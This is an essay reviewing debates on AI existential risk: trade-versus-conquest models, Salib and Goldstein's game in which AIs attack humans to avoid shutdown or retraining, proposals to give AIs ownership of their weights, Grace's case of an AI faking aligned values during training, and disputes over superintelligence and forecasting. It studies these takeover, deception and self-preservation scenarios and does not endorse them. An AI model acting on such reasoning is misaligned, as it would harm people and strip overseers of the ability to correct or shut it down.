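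Suppose the AI has 90 chips and 10 tonnes of copper, everyone else together has 10 chips and 90 tonnes, and each side's satisfaction score is the square root of the product of its chips and its tonnes of copper. Without trade, each side scores 30. If they trade one for one until each has 50 of both, each scores 50. Both sides gain from trade, but the AI gains more by killing everyone and taking what they have, because it then has 100 of both and scores 100.

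The post acknowledges that adding such an option feels "almost like cheating". Its model has no production, so nobody has to mine the copper. A reader asked for a version in which the other traders make things, which could change the result considerably. If both sides produce the same amounts every year and use them up, an AI that kills everyone scores 100 in the first year and 30 in each later year, when it has only its own 10 tonnes of copper. An AI that trades scores 50 every year. After four years, its total is 200 from trading, compared with 190 from killing everyone. Once robots can mine the copper, killing everyone scores higher again.

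The model also assumes that conflict destroys nothing. If the fighting destroyed more than half of everything, the AI would do better to trade, even without production. The model also assumes that the AI can kill everyone. The post grants that this is reasonable to dispute, but argues that anyone who relies on AI being too weak to do this should want strong safeguards to keep it that way.

The theorem assumes no production and no cost of conflict, so it reduces to the inequality above with *C* set to zero and no further gain from keeping the other traders alive. It gives Cowen a formal model, but the model assumes the answers to the difficult questions.

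### Killing out of fear

An AI might also attack people because they could switch it off. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this is unlikely. He points out that people find AI too valuable to slow it down. As long as AI remains that useful, they have no reason to threaten its existence, and it has no need to kill them.

This argument covers only killing in self-defence. An AI that wanted Ana's land for solar panels could have a reason to kill her even if it did not fear her. Gans also treats AI as a single thing, but a company can value AI highly and still delete a particular model. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than one with 80% overlap, so the owner will want to retrain or replace it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. A capable AI with its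 own goals would have reason to expect the same treatment.

Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. In their game, whose numbers are only illustrative, a human "attack" includes shutting AIs down or retraining them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
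|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing if they don't. If humans leave them alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. AIs do better by attacking in either case, and humans reason the same way, so both attack and each side gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000.

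Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. Giving them a right not to be deleted might help a little, but everything AIs gained from it would come from humans. AIs would need at least 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, and humans would do better to leave AIs alone unless they kept at least 3,000. Some division meets both conditions if a successful attack is worth 5,000, but none does if it is worth 3,999. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

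### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Corporations already have these rights. A contract to keep the peace would be worthless, because whoever won a war would also control the courts. But courts can enforce small deals, such as a new vaccine in return for some computing time. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has made more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking, and can keep trading.

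Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But discounting limits the total value of even an endless series of deals. If each deal counts for δ times as much as the one before, the whole series is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, the AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace. With one deal a year, it would have to discount the future by less than 0.06% a year. The discount also has to allow for the chance that trade will end, so an AI that expected robots to replace its human suppliers within a few years would give later deals very little weight.

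The reward for attacking also stays at 5,000 as the two sides grow richer, though in reality they would have more worth taking.

Even if both sides would gain more from trading than from attacking, each should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help each side see that the other intends to trade. They would not give AIs every human right. A right to privacy could let AIs develop dangerous abilities in secret, and AIs with rights to copy or improve themselves could quickly become too powerful for the incentives to work.

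Others reach similar conclusions. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that an AI with legal rights could bargain openly and would have less reason to hide its goals. Hanson, in the Quillette essay, thinks people would lose little by freeing AIs. AIs would be so easy to copy that competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. People who owned other assets could therefore do well without owning AIs. He thinks the main danger is that people will be too afraid to free them.

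But by granting these rights, people could lose some of what the rights are supposed to protect. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their own weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, and of the computers they need to exist. People could not then lawfully retrain or switch off an AI without its consent. If the AI had bad goals, people would have given up the power to correct it in return for its promise to trade. That might still be better than a war, but it would be a bad deal for anyone who thought they could keep control without it.

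Salib and Goldstein propose rights for AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. They say that if the first AIs considered for rights can already overpower humanity with almost no risk to themselves, humanity is dead whether or not it grants them rights.

### What would hold AIs back

An AI would have to be extremely powerful to fight people without losing anything it valued. Salib and Goldstein think it would need cheap weapons that killed people before they could respond and left everything else intact. People who saw defeat coming could destroy what the AI wanted, as retreating armies burn crops, and governments could build a system that destroyed valuable resources automatically after a takeover. An engineered disease comes close to such a weapon, however, because it kills people without damaging factories, though the AI would still need robots to run them.

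AIs might also refrain from taking what people have because they were afraid of one another. Hanson has argued along these lines since 2009, when he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he says retirees can live comfortably on their savings if their new neighbours respect their property, even if those neighbours don't want their skills.

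In 2023 Hanson asked why working adults don't kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks legal punishment and social disapproval deter them more than kindness does. Such a revolt is also hard to organise, and anyone who started one would have to fear being the target of the next. He admits that such revolts have happened and could happen again. He also expects AIs to own a growing share of the world's wealth even if they stay peaceful, so people might live comfortably without playing a central part in running civilisation.

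The comparison with retirees has an obvious weakness, because workers expect to grow old but AIs don't expect to become human. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to address this weakness without assuming that AIs will have any use for human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded. His example is Alaska, whose property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it all, and Alaska would lose a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that Russia's industrial output fell by about 80% when the Bolsheviks took over the country's land and factories after 1917.

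Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that AIs could take property only from those who no longer produce anything, so an AI that still had useful work to do would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that newer models will eventually make every AI obsolete while it still owns what it has saved, so no AI would want a rule that allows others to rob the unproductive. He also asked why humans couldn't avoid obsolescence through constant upgrades if AIs could. Filan answered that AIs may be much easier to upgrade, partly because engineers can record how they trained an AI and look inside it. Assadi replied that a digital emulation of a human should have similar advantages.

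Filan has the stronger argument, at least judging by history, because societies have often robbed one group without frightening the rest. Assadi argues that driving the Cherokee off their land hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and fought harder. That may be true, but the settlers kept trusting one another's land deeds. Assadi considers the British conquest of Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational for the conquerors, and notes that the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The comparison is less alarming because AIs could negotiate with people, though they would also have to want to negotiate.

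Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes dominant or if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly. He gives a 5–10% chance that AI will improve its own software explosively without more chips. He wrote this by January 2026, ten months before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. That estimate is a reason to put the chance above 5%, though it does not show that an explosion has begun, because Anthropic was also adding computing power.

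He also doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, because they will still have secrets and will find it hard to bind their future selves to a promise. They might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a back door in it. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* argues instead that AIs that each want to kill people will probably find a way to cooperate and split the proceeds, especially if only a few companies make the leading models. Salib and Goldstein point out that a million copies of one model with the same goals would in effect be a single decision-maker. Rivalry therefore depends on how many different sets of goals powerful AIs have, and that number could be very small even if there are billions of AIs.

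Even AIs that feared one another might not protect people, because a law that covered only AIs could secure their own property. Hanson's retirement plan works only if AIs use the same law among themselves as with people. Assadi expects them to do so if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually, through organisations that also include humans. If a pension fund and several AIs own shares in the same company, and other AIs have lent it money, taking the pensioners' shares would make every other owner and lender worry about their own claims. If AIs mostly own their own companies and trade with each other, they could exclude people from the law's protection with much less disruption to themselves.

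## Are AIs with different values worse than people and firms with different values?

Hanson wants the law to protect people from machines that don't share their values, and he expects people to need the same protection from other humans. In 2023, he argued that our descendants will soon hold values we would find alien, whether or not anyone builds AI. If he is right, people who fear AI because of its strange values mostly fear the future, and they single out machines because they aren't human.

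He starts from three premises:

1. Human culture is very plastic, as anthropologists have documented in great detail.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed enormously, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. Within the next century or so, technology and the economy will probably start to change more than fifty times faster.

If culture changed fifty times faster than it does today, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years would now. People would live to see descendants who had more power than they did and held beliefs they could not accept. Those descendants would be "unaligned" in the same sense that AI researchers fear. Hanson sees only three differences between this future and the one in which a single AI suddenly improves itself and kills everyone. The AI is made of metal, the change comes faster (implausibly fast, in his view), and a lone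 AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it no longer needs.

He also thinks the fear itself does harm. If people in the past had foreseen the changes that were coming, they would probably have voted against most of them. Fifty years ago, the public had an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future and rejected it. Voters who can picture a future with AI might stop that too, and then block each big change after it until progress ends.

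The first two premises look fairly safe, but the third is harder to separate from AI than Hanson suggests. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. Fifty times faster means doubling every five or six months. Growth models produce nothing like that unless machines do nearly all the work. Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* describes an economy that might double every few months, but there he is writing about AIs and "ems", computer emulations of human brains. Without AIs or ems, cultures would presumably keep changing at about their present speed. Our descendants might still become just as strange, but it would take many centuries, and each generation could object along the way.

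### What Hanson thinks now

Hanson (2025) maintains his view of AI in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As he summarises their case, nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once it is strong enough to kill us, and most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. He objects that this argument proves too much. Culture trains humans and natural selection shapes them, so the same reasoning implies that our great-grandchildren will kill everyone weaker than themselves.

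Some people answered that AI will change faster than human descendants would, or that its desires are easier to reshape. Hanson thinks culture makes humans quite pliable too. As for speed, he doesn't see why calendar time should matter more than the number of events the creatures involved have lived through. But calendar time matters to anyone who has to respond. If a population of AIs went through the equivalent of three centuries of cultural change in a few days, a parliament would have only those few days to notice. Hanson's better point is that people could go on influencing AIs long after training, by watching how they behave and rewarding what they like.

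In September 2026 he published "Don't Other AIs" on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*. To "other" a group is to treat its members as outsiders who deserve suspicion.

He has become much more pessimistic about *human* change, though. He now writes constantly about cultural drift, his term for cultures changing quickly with too little variety and competition left to weed out the changes that don't work. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying he sees his own culture as broken and feels "betrayed and adrift". In *the end of culture*, he proposes remedies, including learning to manage cultures and adopting more competent systems of government.

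This is slightly at odds with his advice to relax about the values of AIs. He can reply that he wants to make future cultures better at surviving, which is different from making them resemble ours, but he still wants to steer them.

He even hopes AI will help. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he suggests that people who would never let capitalism run more of human life may let it run the world of AIs, where competition could be strong enough to end the drift. People could prevent this if they hate AIs too much, or love them so much that they shelter them from the market. Competition among digital minds would be harsh, because with wages at subsistence, failure could again mean poverty or death.

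Hanson expects AIs to resemble people because they will fill jobs that people designed for one another. This will not comfort someone who fears AI values. Once AIs mostly work with other AIs, the pressure to resemble people weakens, and the competition Hanson hopes for would favour whatever survives and multiplies.

### Two fears, and Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes the charge of prejudice seriously but thinks it fails to separate two fears. One is that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill people, overthrow governments and take property. The other is that AIs' values would leave the future almost worthless, even if nobody died violently. Fearing AIs more than future humans is mere partiality only if both fears are mistaken.

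He points out that some differences are worth fearing. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power, his neighbours aren't bigots for worrying. People like Yudkowsky don't object to minds for being made of silicon, and they are generally willing to care about an AI's welfare if it can be happy. Tolerance has always rested on something the parties share. Most people think it is fine to eat apples but not babies, so they already distinguish between what deserves moral concern and what doesn't.

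Carlsmith finds Hanson's case on violence "under-argued". An AI could do an accountant's job perfectly without wanting anything an accountant wants. Hanson also relies on legal and social pressure, which might not bind AIs that held most of the hard power.

A reader of the essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of the charge, which is that people who "other" a group also tend to imagine its members are all alike and on the same side. The reader argued that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because they don't see themselves as a group with common interests. An AI trained to catch other AIs lying might do its job for the same reason. Another reader replied that this helps only if many of the AIs are reliably on people's side, because otherwise people could lose everything to AIs that had no particular loyalty to each other.

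Carlsmith grants Hanson, for the sake of argument, that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants were like *paperclippers*, the stock example of agents that care only about making paperclips. In that case, anyone who wants the future to contain something of value would have a reason to take more care over human values too, but no reason to take less care over AI.

Those on Hanson's side can reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match theirs, so we shouldn't fix the values of whoever comes next. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we carelessly filled the universe with beings who loved suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He would ask whether the *Greeks*, after thinking it over, would be glad that they hadn't fixed our values. Aristotle defended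 slavery, but if someone today could convince him that it was wrong, he would be relieved that he hadn't managed to preserve it.

Hanson can't give that answer, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values. On his account, Aristotle would listen to our arguments and still be appalled. If so, the Greeks lost something they cared about, and by their own standards they would have been right to try to keep it.

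I find no good way for Hanson out of this.

Carlsmith leaves the question open. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be, but he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about steering what future minds will want. He argues that choosing which of two people to create doesn't brainwash anyone, but that present-day AI training looks less like such a choice, so the worry about brainwashing is more serious there.

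### Strange descendants and trained machines

Human descendants inherit human bodies and brains along with their culture. Cicero owned slaves and lived in a city where people watched men kill each other for entertainment, yet readers still recognise his grief when his daughter died. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) thinks biology gives people at least a very strong bias towards certain values, and that AI systems need not have it. He also thinks much of the apparent drift in human values resulted from technology. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it actually did. Gene editing could loosen these biological limits, which for now apply to people but not to AIs.

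AIs learn from an enormous amount of human behaviour, and Grace thinks they may learn values as well as they have learned faces. Yudkowsky once argued that human value is fragile, because an AI that shared all our values except avoiding boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks very wrong without a nose, yet software that generates portraits almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and a programmer trying to list human values might make a similar mistake. If people also learn their values from examples, an AI's errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and more data would shrink them.

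One of Grace's readers pointed out that faces are easier to check than values. Anyone can see that a face has no nose, but a missing value may show up only in a situation that hasn't happened yet. Grace herself names the worst case, an AI that understands it is in training and pretends to have the right values until it is free to act on its own.

A reader of Hanson's 2025 post offered a more hopeful comparison, from the philosopher Maarten Boudry. Dogs evolved too, but breeders decided which ones reproduced and selected against aggression. Companies likewise select for friendly AIs and rush to fix the ones that misbehave. The comparison has some merit, but unlike a dog, an AI might hide its hostility until it was more powerful than the company that made it.

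Other readers argued about whether anyone can predict how training goes wrong. Falk Lieder thought that a taste for sucralose was predictable, because evolution gave us a crude detector for sugar and chemists found something else that triggers it. He suggested that engineers might anticipate similar failures in AI. Erich Grunewald replied that such reasoning would hardly have helped anyone foresee poetry, chess or monasticism.

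 Both can be right, since knowing that something will go wrong is easier than knowing what.

People have thousands of years of evidence about what humans do with armies and treasuries, but none about what a chatbot would do with them. In conversation, a present-day chatbot probably resembles an educated American more than an Aztec priest would have, and Mechanize's founders think that even AI's misbehaviour looks human. But Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says that humanity currently knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people, though it adds that AI could eventually become the more reliable of the two.

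### Why corporations haven't killed everyone

Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the standard argument for AI catastrophe and finds that most of it is still plausible. Large companies can do things that no individual can, they seek power, they pursue goals that nobody would want pursued without limit, and nobody knows how to make those goals match society's. Yet corporations have caused serious problems without ending humanity. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough to be deadly. In that case, she says, the argument has to include those differences so that it applies to AI but not to corporations.

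AIs with different values can be worse than firms with different values, and the most important difference is probably that firms rely on human staff. If a chemical company decided to poison the atmosphere, thousands of employees would have to carry out the plan. Any of them could refuse or call a newspaper, and the poison would endanger them all. The company would also lose its customers and shareholders.

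Having human staff protects people much less when a company can exploit them without killing them. The East India Company conquered and ruled much of India with its own army, and employing humans throughout did not stop it. The British government took over in 1858, but Indians did not govern themselves until 1947. The Company did not want to get rid of the population because it lived off their taxes and labour.

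A company that replaced its staff with AIs would lose most of these restraints. It would also become more coherent, since, as Forethought observes, an institution today has to delegate work to people whose goals often differ from its own, whereas AGI could do every task the institution needs to survive. Obedient AIs wouldn't refuse orders, and if the AIs were disobedient, no staff would be there to notice and object. So the record of corporations, though good evidence about organisations that need people, is much weaker evidence about those that don't.

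### Nobody voted for farming

Garfinkel questions whether people have any control over the future to lose. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and epidemic disease should follow, and nobody chose the modern world either. He argues that no generation really chooses what comes next as long as groups compete and cultures drift.

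He still thinks AI could harm the future far more by our standards than farming did by hunter-gatherers' standards. But he would replace the worry about "losing control of the future" with three more specific ones. He worries that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, that future people might be unusually unhappy with their world, and that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take charge of its future for the first time.

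The film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world, illustrates the first of these. Those people may have almost as much say over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did, but they have far less say over their own lives.

Garfinkel adds that all three could happen even if AIs did roughly what their users asked. Similarly, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control, failed for political reasons that better bomb design would not have fixed.

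One of his readers replied that humanity can lose the *potential* to control its future without ever having used it. That seems right, and people have used some of it. Nobody planned the spread of slavery, but governments abolished it, and voters have removed leaders they disliked. Those governments and voters corrected part of the course of history without choosing all of it, and they could do so because the slaveholders and leaders were not strong enough to stop them permanently. Losing control of AI systems would end that kind of correction, which farming never did.

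### Whose future should it be?

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Hanson treats a preference for human successors as arbitrary, like other kinds of favouritism towards one's own group. Most people condemn favouritism towards their own race but approve of parents who put their own children first. Whether a preference for humanity is more like the first or the second is a moral question that no study of trained models will settle.

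Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Hanson mainly about whether future AIs would feel joy. They think a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe if engineers carefully built it to, but that the machines companies are on course to build would do neither. Hanson thinks joy is probably common among minds. A universe of joyful machines would be very different from one of automated factories that benefit no one, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a machine feels joy.

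A future full of happy AIs would not satisfy everyone. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Others would accept a future in which people survive but are no longer in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big companies, who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and, with luck, benevolently. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than everyone dying. Over three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there considered it one of the better possibilities.

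## Can machine intelligence run far ahead of human intelligence?

The AI developer whom Teslo met assumed that a superintelligence is possible, as do most people who fear one. But Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If they are right, it makes no sense to debate whether a superintelligence would rule kindly.

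### Is a jumbo jet bigger than a person?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no good definition, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. If they are right, the popular picture of a line running from mouse to chimpanzee to Einstein, with AI far to the right, means very little.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues, in Joseph Walker's podcast episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that intelligence is "a gadget", a mechanism that solves certain problems in certain environments and may fail in others. He thinks people wrongly borrow from IQ tests the idea of something that Einstein had more of than the man in the street, then imagine purifying it and putting even more of it into a computer. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, goes further in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*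 and compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, which are matters of judgement. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks the confusion does practical harm. The subtitle of his *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April, parodies such arguments with seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. AI Futures calls this its favourite reply and adds similar puzzles. Is a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide bigger than a person? If weight is the right measure, does a hot-air balloon have negative size? Isn't a person standing on top of a train larger than either the person or the train? These are fair questions about what "size" means, but they don't change the fact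 that a jumbo jet is bigger than a person.

AI Futures argues that intelligence works the same way. Nobody can say whether Einstein was cleverer than Mozart, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and ignoring that difference would lead to bad predictions about both.

The parody works because superintelligence, as most people in this debate use the word, doesn't need a single scale. If a machine were better than every living person at chemistry, law, hacking and running a company, we could say it was ahead without deciding how much each ability counts. We would need to weigh the abilities against each other only if people were still better at some of them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also argues that abilities can have many dimensions and still be ranked.

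The objection is stronger against predictions that infer one ability from another. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can learn something from an exam result. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that they can still fail at a problem very similar to one they have solved. In one test problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025, Apple researchers found that irrelevant details of this kind made every model they tested do substantially worse.

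Those models are now old, and this particular failure may not last. But Mitchell's general point is that success at hard mathematics is a poor guide to how a machine will do elsewhere. Someone who infers from a brilliant proof that AI will soon outmanoeuvre governments is assuming that the correlation extends well beyond the tests. Evidence about how well AI can manoeuvre would be a better basis for that prediction.

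### Whose power is it?

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that power, not intelligence, is what matters to society. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and humans have gained most of theirs through technology. An airline pilot has much the same brain as a Stone Age hunter but far more power. If AI is another human technology, the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be ahead.

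*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is true only "by construction". They count whatever an AI learns to do as something people with that AI can do, so people with AI can never fall behind AI alone. But people have those abilities only as long as the AI does what they want. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, whose job was to protect the Roman emperor, killed the emperor Pertinax and auctioned off the throne. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning implies that an emperor with a guard is always stronger than the guard, because it counts the guard's swords as his even though the guard can turn them on him.

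The argument about power assumes that AI is aligned with people, so it can't show that misaligned AI would be harmless. It may still be right about AI that stays under control.

Even when people work with AI, they may not add much to what it can do alone. Garry Kasparov beat 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He then promoted teams of a human and a computer, and for years he maintained that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, that advantage ended in about 2013, and the human has added nothing since. Narayanan and Kapoor know this history but think chess is unusual because so much depends on speed. The paper offers a counterexample in predicting how proteins fold, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

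A person who adds nothing to a chess team does no harm, but in a business or an army the same person would slow the team down, and a rival without one would have an advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger when they separate intelligence from power. The world's most powerful people are seldom its cleverest, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people can hire clever ones and use their intelligence. This is mildly encouraging, because it means people can direct others who are more intelligent than they are, as politicians have done with physicists whose equations they couldn't follow. But the comparison with AI is limited, because those physicists lived under the same laws as everyone else and couldn't make a million copies of themselves.

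Each gain in intelligence might also bring a smaller gain in power, an idea that the writer Richard Hanania discussed with Pinker by email in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. A machine much more intelligent than any human would then get little extra power from its advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor have turned a version of this idea into two testable predictions.

### The forecasting contest

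Some tasks have *irreducible error*, which no amount of skill can remove because the world is partly random. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many important tasks have irreducible error and that trained people already perform close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

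AI Futures agrees that limits exist and that forecasting is a good example, but sees no reason why the limit should be at the level of the best humans. The fastest runner reaches about 25 miles an hour, for example, while the physical limit is the speed of light. Forecasting has already passed levels that someone could have taken for the limit. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters available. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified *superforecasters*, ordinary people with an exceptional record, and later researchers found that teams of them and clever ways of averaging their answers did better still.

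Kaplan makes a related claim that AI can't keep improving itself forever. He imagines rewriting a web browser so that it fetches a page in one second instead of ten, and then in a tenth of a second. The improvement must eventually stop, because the browser can never fetch a page before you ask for it. That is true, but by then the browser in his example is already a hundred times faster.

Forecasting has the advantage that anyone can keep score. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average of

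(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better.

ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters by this measure. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress, and extrapolated that AI would draw level in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

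Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters and the newest models have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Other reports that AI had caught up relied on questions about events that had already happened, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* warns that the answers can leak into such tests.

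The forecasting site Metaculus avoids both problems by having a team of bots and a team of professional forecasters predict the same future events. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these figures:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
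|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The difference in the summer was so small that chance could easily explain it, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But professional forecasters have noticed the change. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reverses his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He has an interest in the matter because he now works with an AI forecasting company, but the public leaderboard he cites showed bots in five of the top ten places in August.

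Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says that events are already falsifying this prediction, but that is premature, because AI has so far only roughly matched trained people. That result is consistent with either a ceiling near the human level or continued improvement past it. The scores for 2027 should help to show which is right.

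One result does favour the ceiling. Some ForecastBench questions include the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters scored by 11 August, human or machine, had reliably beaten the price they were given. This may be because there is little left to know about such questions. But a market price already combines the views of many well-informed people, so it is much harder to beat than any one of them.

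Even if AI can't forecast more accurately than the best humans, it could gain an advantage by answering far more questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question. An equally accurate AI could answer thousands in an afternoon. A general with a superforecaster's view of every road and enemy officer would have an advantage over one who could ask about only six of them, even if no single answer was better than a human's. Anyone who plans to cause events also needs to forecast how one event would change the chance of another. Alexander lists abilities of this kind that nobody has tested properly yet, such as whether AI can judge how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

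There is less evidence on persuasion, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about it is still mostly untested. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 in which the language model GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the person, was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-to-one debates. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which is very different from changing their opinions in a debate. The essay also mentions suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. These cases don't show whether a skilled human manipulator with the same access would have done better or worse.

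### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden take-off

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on their shared blog about whether one AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI good enough to improve its own design would become better at improving it, and might go from unremarkable to unstoppable before anyone else could react. People came to call this scenario "foom".

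Hanson has never put the probability of such a lead at zero, but he thinks the idea depends on a mistaken view of intelligence. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that a capable mind consists of many tools, none of them fully general, as an industrial economy consists of many machines. He thinks most of the value is in the specific tools. Nobody can invent them all at once, so whoever builds advanced AI will depend on parts and ideas from thousands of other people, who will be only slightly behind.

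Hanson supports this with evidence about how *lumpy* innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 didn't improve perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps account for a small part of the total improvement. Citations to academic papers follow much the same pattern in every field, and the most famous papers receive only a modest share. When AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Hanson accepted that this was a lump, but no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

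Yudkowsky replied that brains are a better guide than locomotives. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same parts, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. A modest change in the brain apparently had enormous effects. He added that AI, unlike a locomotive, could improve its own design, and he compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Workers added layers of uranium and graphite with little effect until each splitting atom caused, on average, very slightly more than one other to split. The reaction then doubled every couple of minutes.

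Hanson replies that humans owe their success to language and culture, which several modest improvements to the brain made possible. On this account, progress came from millions of people copying and improving one another's techniques over thousands of years, rather than from a leap in any individual brain. He said in 2019 that he would reconsider if researchers found important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates.

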